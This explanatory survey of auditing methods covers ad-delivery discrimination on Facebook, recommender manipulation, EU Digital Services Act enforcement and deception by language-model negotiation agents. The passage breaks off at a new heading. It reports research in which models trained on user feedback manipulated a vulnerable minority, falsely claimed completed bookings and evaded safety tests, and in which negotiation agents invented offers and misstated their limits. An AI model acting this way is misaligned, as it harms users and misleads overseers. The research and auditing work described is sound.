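Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced the method in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They ran job ads on Facebook with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for timber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. They also made some pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still read the picture. The audiences remained skewed, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the pictures itself rather than just learning from users' reactions.

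*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why Facebook shows some job ads to more men, as they might for timber work. It paired ads for jobs that need much the same qualifications but have different shares of men and women in their existing workforces. One pair advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, which has more women. Software that selected only for qualifications should have shown both ads to the same mix of people. Other pairs advertised jobs for software engineers at two technology companies and for sales staff in cars and jewellery. For all three kinds of job, Facebook showed the ads to audiences skewed by sex in the direction of the existing workforce. The same test on LinkedIn found no such skew.

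An innocent explanation is still possible, since more women may prefer driving for Instacart to driving for Domino's. But a platform that acts on this preference also withholds the Domino's ad from women who don't share it.

### Turning a dispute into a target

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. A court approved a settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

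The settlement replaced the question of the right audience with an agreed formula. An ad's eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Each group's eligible share, E, is its share of all the ad views in that audience, and its delivery share, D, is its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

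summed over the groups g. It is roughly the fraction of views that would have to move between groups to make the shares match. The formula gives more weight to heavy users. If 1,000 eligible men see 200 ads a month each and 1,000 eligible women see 300, the eligible shares are 40% and 60%, and an ad shown equally to men and women has a variance of 10%.

While a housing ad runs, the VRS measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers its bids to reduce it. In January 2023, Meta and the department agreed on how many ads must have a variance of at most 10%, and how many at most 5%. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 views, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

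| Variance | Target share of ads | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its four targets for ads with at least 300 views.

Meta proposed the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, and pays it with the department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got the same figures. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. As Imana and colleagues point out, the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads.

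Guidehouse tested Meta's calculation on artificial data. It also estimated how much undersized samples and uncounted views could have made Meta's results look better, and found the effect smaller than the margin by which Meta beat its targets. Guidehouse's defence of the race figures is weaker. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and counts a person as a member of a group only if the estimated probability is above 50%. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cut-off, but accepted it because other researchers and regulators use it.

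### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues adapted the paired method to test the VRS. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with one ad in each pair labelled as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and the other unlabelled. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta requires the label on housing ads. They spent $20 on each ad over 24 hours.

The system clearly changed who saw the ads. The audience for a hair-product ad was about 60–65% Black without it and 43–44% Black with it. The audit also reports that variance by race fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the auditors couldn't see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average.

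More worryingly, ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. These results don't depend on the earlier estimate. The two copies of each ad went to different people so that they wouldn't compete with each other, which means differences in demand from rival advertisers may have affected individual pairs.

### Objections to the target

A platform can meet the target by showing an ad to fewer people. In the timber example, with 1,000 auctions for men and 1,000 for women, the ad reaches 600 men and 400 women. Raising the bid for women by half would let the ad reach 600 of each, while cutting the bid for men by a third would let it reach only 400 of each. If the eligible shares are equal, both changes bring the variance to zero, but the second doesn't show the ad to any more women. Imana and colleagues found that both groups saw less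 of the hair-product ad in four of six comparisons.

The researchers avoided this loss in the vast majority of comparisons by splitting the 20 dollars equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did. Advertisers often don't know their audience's sex or race, so *Into the Unknown* also set aside part of the budget for people whose demographics were unknown. In a real campaign for small-business owners, this reduced the skew while limiting the extra cost.

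The target also counts views rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has an equal split. Because every ad counts the same, Meta could also leave the largest ones skewed. The rules allow 19% of ads to miss the 10% target for race, and in a sample of American political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of views. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and a reviewer could check by weighting each ad by its views.

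The binding targets cover only housing ads. Meta volunteered to apply the system to employment and credit ads, but when the auditors labelled the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. College ads fall outside all three categories. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta over them in Washington, D.C. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* notes that an earlier audit by Princeton researchers found the same pattern. The court refused to dismiss the suit in July 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*.

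Finally, the target doesn't show whether click predictions or rival bids caused the skew. This is defensible because a tenant who never sees a flat advertised is no better off for knowing the cause. But if the predictions are at fault, they will go on skewing every kind of ad that the system doesn't correct. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes relying less on those predictions and instead asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want.

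### After June 2026

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department seems to have said publicly what has happened to the system since. The department's case page, which dates from January 2025, lists no reviews covering the period after August 2024. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, found no substantive change to Meta's help page on housing, employment and financial ads between 28 June and 1 August. This suggests that Meta still uses the labels, though it may no longer make the bid adjustments behind them.

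An outsider could repeat the paired test to check whether Meta still runs the system at full strength. The 72 ads in the original test cost at most 1,440 dollars in total. If the label no longer changes who sees a hair-product ad, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

### Querying the ranking scores

Paired ads show that a platform's delivery is skewed, but they reveal little about why. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed a more direct approach, platform-supported auditing, in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023). An auditor submits an ad and a list of people whose sex or race is known. The platform uses its software to score the ad's relevance to each person, then returns the distribution of scores for each group without revealing individual scores.

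In the timber example, this would show which of the two causes was responsible. Men would have higher scores than women if click predictions caused the skew, and the same scores as women if rival bids did.

The platform protects users by adding random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy. With enough noise, adding or removing any one person makes little difference to what the auditor is likely to see, but the noise mostly averages out over a large group. For one common measure of fairness, the researchers calculate that the auditor typically needs four times as many people as without the noise, and at most 6.34 times as many.

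The auditor still has to trust that the platform is returning the scores it uses. Also running a few paired ads would help. If they showed a large skew that neither the reported scores nor rival bids could explain, the auditor would have reason to doubt the reported scores.

### Charging advertisers for harm to others

Ads can also harm people outside the auction, for example by spreading false health claims. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the auctioneer audit some advertisers at random and fine them according to the harm they cause.

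Suppose one ad is worth 5 dollars to its advertiser but does 4 dollars of harm to others, and a harmless ad is worth 3 dollars. In a second-price auction the harmful ad wins, for a net benefit of 1 dollar. If the auctioneer audits one winner in ten and fines this advertiser 40 dollars if it is audited, the expected fine is 4 dollars. The advertiser then bids only 1 dollar, and the harmless ad wins. Parker and colleagues prove that if expected fines exactly equal the harm, and advertisers whose ads benefit others receive matching rewards, the auction picks the ads with the greatest total benefit. They also consider fining everyone who takes part, which can keep harmful advertisers out but doesn't change how the remaining ones bid.

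The scheme can backfire if audits are inaccurate. In the paper's example, a beneficial ad is worth 1 dollar to its advertiser and a harmful one 2 dollars. The auctioneer audits a tenth of winners, fining 50% of the harmful advertisers it audits and wrongly fining 40% of the beneficial ones. A fine above 25 dollars drives out the beneficial advertiser, but the harmful one stays until the fine exceeds 40 dollars.

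Parker and colleagues estimate, partly from users' notes about misleading posts on X, that audits of political ads on one large platform could be worth $1–10 million a month. They call the figure illustrative and too rough to use as a forecast.

Their scheme is better suited to false health claims than to skewed ad delivery. An auditor can often establish that a claim is false, but the harm from a skewed audience depends on who one thinks should have seen the ad. The scheme would also fine the wrong party, because the advertisers in the paired experiments targeted everyone equally and the platform's software produced the skew.

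## Measuring whether a recommender manipulates its users

The click predictions used to decide who sees an ad also help decide which posts and videos people see. High engagement may mean that people like what they see, but the recommender may also be showing them things they wouldn't choose on reflection, changing what they want, or profiting most from people who find it hard to stop. An auditor needs different evidence for each of these problems, because one can occur without the others. For example, a feed full of betting videos may exploit a gambling addict without changing what he wants. Another feed may turn a casual viewer into someone who is obsessed with politics and very happy with what the feed shows her.

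### Comparing what people click with what they say they want

Ranking by engagement relies on the assumption that people's behavior shows what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by surveying 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

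The chronological tweets are a useful baseline because they reflect the user's own choice of accounts. If the ranked tweets are angrier than the chronological ones, the reason isn't just that the user follows angry people. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
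| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but the ranking picked political tweets that they wanted less. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform, so more time spent doesn't show that people wanted everything in the feed.

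Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said they wanted, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may sincerely prefer a one-sided feed, so a feed can match what they say they want and still divide them. With only twenty tweets to choose from, though, the researchers may have had few civil ones from the other side.

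The survey also asked people to rate twenty tweets one after another, which is unlike scrolling. Its sample skewed young, with 53% of participants under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. A deeper problem is that people may sincerely endorse tastes that the feed gave them.

### How changing what people want can pay

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines user tampering as a recommender changing people's preferences or opinions to increase their later engagement. This can happen whenever recommendations affect what people want and some wants are easier to satisfy than others.

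Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article they are shown annoys them and raises their click rate on left-wing articles by five percentage points, up to a limit of 75%. Over 30 recommendations, a feed of only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. A feed of seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones gets about 18, of which 0.7 come from the right-wing articles. A recommender that maximises total clicks would therefore start with the right-wing articles, while one that looks only one click ahead never would.

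Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning program on simulated users of this kind. It first tested whether a user leaned left or right, then mostly showed articles from the opposing side, and in the second half of the session showed articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It did the same with users who weren't in its training, but not with centrists, whose views its recommendations couldn't shift. A much simpler program, which tried the sources at random for a while and then stuck with the most successful one, got a similar number of clicks, so tampering wasn't necessary for a good score.

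The researchers built the annoyance effect into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that a program can find and use such an effect, but not that real people respond this way. Field experiments that showed people more content from the opposing party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a precise test. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what people want. An auditor could run this test in a simulation by training the recommender twice, once with that effect and once without it, but could not run it with real users.

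### Estimating induced preference shifts

An induced preference shift is a change in what users want that the recommender itself causes. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating such shifts before a platform launches a new recommender. A model is trained on the platform's existing records of what it offered people and what they chose, and learns to infer each person's current preferences and predict their next choice. The auditor then simulates people using the new recommender, adds each simulated choice to their history, and tracks how their preferences change. Repeating the simulation with a baseline recommender gives a set of "safe shifts", which are changes the auditor has decided not to worry about. The auditor should investigate any shifts under the new recommender that are far from these.

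The distance between the two is

$$D = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t \;-\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

where x_t describes the item the user chose at step t, u_t is the user's preferences under the new recommender, and u_t^safe is what they would have been under the baseline. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the engagement it would produce. The formula therefore measures how much more the user engages with the chosen items than they would have if their preferences had shifted only in the safe way.

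Suppose a user's interest in sport and politics would be 0.6 and 0.4 under the baseline, but is 0.1 and 0.9 under the new recommender. Each political video the user picks produces engagement of 0.9 instead of 0.4, so ten of them give a distance of 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the auditor's limit is 2, the auditor should examine the recommender more closely. However, the distance can be zero even when the user's preferences have shifted. This would happen if the recommender had reduced the user's interest in sport to zero, left the interest in politics at 0.4 and offered only political videos. An auditor should therefore also compare the preferences directly.

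Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They scored each recommender's choices by the preferences users ended up with, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
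| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that would have been worthless to users with their original preferences. The recommender that looked only one step ahead also shifted preferences, though less, so banning long-term planning wouldn't solve the problem. The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily.

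Auditors of a real platform would have to rely on the learned model both to simulate users and to score the results. In that version of the test, the model's three scores for the unpenalised long-term recommender totalled 7.17, against a true total of 3.36. Its scores for the penalised one totalled 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the worse one, so the method is safer for choosing between two recommenders than for deciding whether one of them passes a fixed limit.

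This would be harder with real users, because an auditor can check the model's predictions only against the users' choices. Someone who watches more political videos in October may have developed a taste for politics, or may be watching because of an election in November.

### Is the choice of baseline a value judgement?

A critic can object that the auditor determines the result by choosing the baseline. Suppose someone's interest in politics starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.6 under the recommender. It would have reached 0.3 with random videos and 0.7 with a chronological feed of posts from politically active friends. The recommender has increased this person's interest by 0.4 compared with the starting level and by 0.3 compared with random videos, but reduced it by 0.1 compared with the chronological feed.

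Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline, because a random feed reflects whatever people happen to upload. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, it shifted users' interests in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Ideally, they would compare with a person who could see and digest everything available, and they use the random feed only as a rough substitute. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline is no better, since interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed.

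No baseline is free of values, as the objection says, but that doesn't make the measurement arbitrary. How much two feeds differ in their effects on the same group of people is a factual question, and auditors can report the answer for several baselines. A shift that appears against all of them is more worrying than one that appears against only one. EU law requires very large platforms to offer a version of their feed that isn't based on profiling, which gives auditors a baseline that real people use. Auditors must still judge which shifts are acceptable, and they should state that judgement openly.

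### When the system treats a small minority differently

A system can treat most people well and earn extra approval by harming a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some, whom the researchers had described as gullible or overdependent, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still advising everyone else properly. It still did so when the researchers didn't mention gullibility in the descriptions.

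Standard tests did not detect this manipulation. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language were no different from before training. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Filtering out harmful conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the model had to book tickets with a broken tool, filtering stopped it from falsely claiming that it had made the booking, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

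Averages hide this kind of targeting. Suppose a model gives harmful advice to 90% of susceptible users and to nobody else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate is 1.8%, and a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of containing no susceptible users. An auditor can find the problem much more easily by running each conversation twice and changing only the trait that makes the user susceptible, which is the same idea as running paired ads. With 50 such pairs, the auditor would expect about 45 harmful answers to the susceptible users and none to the others.

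The auditor has to guess which trait matters, though, and Williams and colleagues note that only those who trained the model can check it on the kinds of conversation it was trained on. Their users were simulated and their models fairly small, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial systems do this. But recommenders learn from user feedback in much the same way, so they have a similar incentive.

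An auditor could start by calculating what share of total viewing time comes from groups who may be at risk, such as children watching after midnight. A large share isn't proof of exploitation, because enthusiasts also watch a lot. The share becomes much stronger evidence if the same people say they want to watch less and the feed responds to their attempts to stop by showing them more of what keeps them watching.

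### What each audit design can establish

Auditors have several ways to study a live feed.

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How the feed responds to scripted behaviour | Real people may not behave like the script |
| Donated browsing data | What real people saw and clicked | Volunteers may be unusual, and the data don't show what they would otherwise have seen |
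| Measures of steering | Whether people can change their feed when they try | People may not try, or may steer towards something harmful |
| Randomised feed changes | What a change does to the people who use the feed | Most last only days or weeks |

Test accounts cost little to run and don't need the platform's permission. In 2023 Amnesty International used automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds to study TikTok's "For You" feed. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts that had watched mental-health content were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the number shown to accounts without that interest. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that Amnesty's two major studies found that the feed can draw children who engage with such videos towards depressive and suicidal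 content. This is good evidence about how the feed responds to what an account watches, but automated accounts can't show how the videos affect a child's mood, and a real child might scroll past them.

YouTube shows why that distinction matters. Many people suspected that its recommendations led users to politically extreme videos, but later studies of real users found, as Milli and colleagues recount, that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The recommender may still have played a part earlier, since people tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them.

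Experiments can measure how much control users have over a recommender. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation gave more than 20,000 volunteers a browser button for rejecting YouTube videos. The button sent YouTube a different signal for each group of volunteers and no signal for a control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, but "Dislike" prevented only 12%. In 2021 Curmei, Dean and Recht proposed a more theoretical measure, which is the highest probability of being recommended a given item that a user could achieve by changing their own ratings. It is hard to argue that a feed gives people what they want if it ignores their clear requests to stop. But someone in a low mood may steer a responsive feed towards videos that make their mood worse.

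### Re-ranking the feed on X

Only a randomised change to a feed can directly show the feed's effect on people, and until recently making one required the platform's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) avoided this requirement by using a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed. The extension used a language model to score political posts on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. It then moved posts showing at least four of these signs up or down, depending on the participant's group.

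The experiment ran in summer 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered those of the treatment groups for a week. One group saw 91% fewer of the hostile posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more than its control group. The researchers then asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100.

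| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Change in anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that a change in warmth of this size normally takes American society about three years, but both intervals come close to zero. The researchers also measured warmth only a day after the experiment ended, and the effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by the final survey. The result is more convincing because moving posts in opposite directions changed feelings in opposite directions. Most participants also reported no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

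The experiment shows how hostile posts affect people, but not how many of them X's ranking adds. Piccardi and colleagues think the ranking probably promotes such posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. But they found that the hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Milli and colleagues' comparison of X's ranking with a chronological feed is better evidence on whether the ranking promotes hostile posts, though it dates from 2023.

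The re-ranking had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. If that held up in a larger study, X could reduce hostility with little harm to its business. The method is also valuable to auditors because it doesn't require X's cooperation, although it works only in a web browser and X could break it by changing its site.

### The feed that changed during the experiment

Working with the platform gives researchers far more data, but the platform keeps control of the system under study. In 2020 Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US election. One experiment switched a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy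 content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation. A related experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, quotes him as finding "limited evidence" that the platforms' effects on what people see carry over to their political attitudes.

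A different team, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so for much of that time its control group wasn't using Facebook's normal feed. In a separate dataset from Meta, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

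This could change the conclusion considerably. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose such content made up 10% of the chronological feed and therefore 5.9% of the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24%, that share would normally have been 7.8%, only 22% lower than the chronological feed's. This is a rough illustration, because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

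Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the replies. Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the study, that the company had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. The study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the one Facebook used at the time. They said that their paper had warned that a different feed might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood.

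Their reply is fair but incomplete. Bagchi and colleagues don't show that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, but readers naturally took the study as evidence about Facebook's usual algorithm. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, while Meta could alter the system without publicly recording the changes. An auditor should require a dated log of every significant change. A better safeguard would be for the platform to keep a small group of users on an unchanged feed, so that the auditor could measure the effect of each change.

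### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this a legal duty for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to users' mental wellbeing, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An independent auditor must check each year whether the platform has met its obligations, and the platform must publish the auditor's report, though it can remove confidential information.

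The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The law limits the resulting conflict of interest: an auditor can't make its fee depend on the result, can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't sell it related services in the year before or after the audit. But an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Several large platforms received a negative overall opinion, which requires failing only one obligation. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, was already investigating. These were often the most important duties. The audits also deal mainly with compliance, so an auditor can confirm that a platform assessed a risk and adopted measures against it without measuring whether the platform's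 feed changes what users want.

Access for outside researchers may therefore reveal more about manipulation. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data to study systemic risks. The law's preamble mentions data on the testing of recommender systems, which could include the results of experiments a platform has already run on its users. These results could show, for example, whether a change increased viewing time mainly among teenagers at night.

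### Enforcement and addictive design

Some of the first enforcement concerned this access. Matheson, a law firm, reports that in 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that TikTok had broken its duties to make advertising transparent and to give researchers data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers. This was its first final decision that a platform had broken the DSA.

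In February 2026 the European Commission published its preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender could encourage compulsive use, and had disregarded warning signs such as how long children use the app at night (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scrolling, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok replied that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*, 2026).

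The Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram in July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Meta could be up to 12 billion dollars (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026). In November the Commission added a preliminary finding about TikTok's "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) notes that the finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

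These findings concern whether the companies assessed and reduced risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok manipulated or harmed any particular user. That makes the law easier to enforce, but it also means the findings don't measure manipulation. In the February case, the Commission relied on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research and interviews with experts.

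Slaughter and May, another law firm, asks what the Commission needs to prove before it can force a platform to change its design. A randomised test would be the most direct evidence. TikTok could switch off infinite scrolling for a random 1% of users for several months, then compare their night-time use and what they say about their own use with everyone else's. If those users used the app less at night and were glad of it, TikTok would find it hard to argue that infinite scrolling only gave them what they wanted.

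## Finding deception and exploitation in negotiation agents

An auditor who stages a negotiation can decide what both sides want, instead of having to estimate it as with TikTok's users. The auditor sets each side's reservation value (the worst deal it will accept), writes the facts about the goods and lets the agent bargain. There is no correct price, but the auditor knows which of the agent's statements are false and how much each side gained, which overseers of real markets rarely know.

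### Why a lopsided price proves little

Suppose the auditor tells a seller's agent to accept 60 dollars or more for a bicycle, and a buyer to pay 100 at most. The 40 dollars between these limits is the bargaining surplus, the total gain available from a deal. If the price is p, the seller's share of the surplus is

$$\frac{p - 60}{100 - 60}$$

At a price of 95 dollars the seller takes 35 of the 40 dollars, or 87.5%, and the buyer gets 5.

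That split could come from the order of the offers. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) had ten models bargain with copies of themselves. When both sides knew each other's limits and could send six messages in total, sellers run by Grok 4.7 took 98.7% of the surplus if they made the first offer and 17.4% if the buyer did. An auditor who saw only the deals in which the seller went first might suspect exploitation.

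If the seller had claimed that someone else had offered 94 dollars, when the auditor had put no other buyer in the test, that would be much stronger evidence of deception. Charging more for the same bicycle whenever the buyer seemed hurried or poorly informed would suggest exploitation.

### Checking statements against planted facts

To test for deception, the auditor gives the agent a fact it would profit from hiding. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), the seller of a used car knows something bad about its condition that the buyer doesn't. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), the seller has a private list of problems and the buyer asks about them one at a time. The seller writes a reply and chooses one of two actions, disclose or conceal. That choice labels the reply as honest or deceptive, so nobody has to interpret its wording. However, offering an explicit option to conceal may prompt the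 agent to hide problems it would otherwise have disclosed.

Finding deception in a free conversation requires reading what the agents wrote. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a language model, GPT-5.2, do this with access to both sides' reservation values (the highest price the buyer would pay and the lowest the seller would accept). Five models bargained over ten cheap groceries, such as rice and soap, in 320 negotiations each. The judge rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest), with 1 for misleading but technically true statements and 2 for withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both reservation values, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. In one negotiation, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its lowest acceptable price by about a dollar.

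The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models under test, so people should check a sample of its ratings, including both conversations it passed and conversations it marked down. *Thinking Out Loud* adds a monitor that warns the buyer during the negotiation when it detects deception. The researchers validated only the monitor's alerts, so their results show how many alerts were false but not how many lies the monitor missed.

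Agents sometimes lie about the negotiation itself. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented alternative offers, and that OpenAI's o4-mini did this the most. When two agents were swapping goods in one of Erdogan and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced", although it would have raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal.

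A planted fact can show that a statement is false, but not that it affected the price. To measure the effect, the auditor can replay the bicycle negotiation many times from just before the false claim, leaving that claim out. If the buyer then pays 80 dollars on average instead of 95, the claim cost the buyer about 15 dollars.

### Swapping the buyer

To test for exploitation, the auditor keeps the bicycle and both reservation values fixed and changes only what the buyer reveals about itself. Suppose relaxed buyers pay 78 dollars on average and hurried ones pay 90. Hurried buyers might pay more because they give in sooner, even if the seller treats everyone alike. To rule this out, the auditor can script identical offers for both versions and add one sentence, such as "I need it tonight", to one of them. If the seller still asks the hurried buyer for more, it is responding to the buyer's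 hurry.

The auditor can also change what the agent knows about the other side. Erdogan and colleagues first told both agents only whether a profitable deal existed, then gave them each other's exact limits. They scored each agreement from 0, when one side takes the whole surplus, to 1, when the sides share it equally. With six messages, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17 when the agents knew these limits, roughly the difference between a 67–33 split and a 96–4 split. It also reached agreement more often, in 100% of negotiations instead of 80%, so a high rate of completed deals does not show that the deals are fair. Most of the other models did better overall when they knew the limits.

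These results matter for real shops because they may be able to guess a customer's limit from the customer's browsing history. An auditor could present a shop's agent with the same customer, with and without a browsing history that suggests wealth, and compare the prices it quotes.

Large tournaments can supply many kinds of counterparts. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), competitors submitted prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other, and another model scored how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Warmth was an important factor in success. Dominance helped agents take more of the value in the deals they reached but had no significant effect on other outcomes. The warmth score doesn't measure whether an agent told the truth, so an auditor would still have to plant facts to distinguish a friendly agent from one that flatters and misleads.

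### Comparing the agent with an honest negotiator

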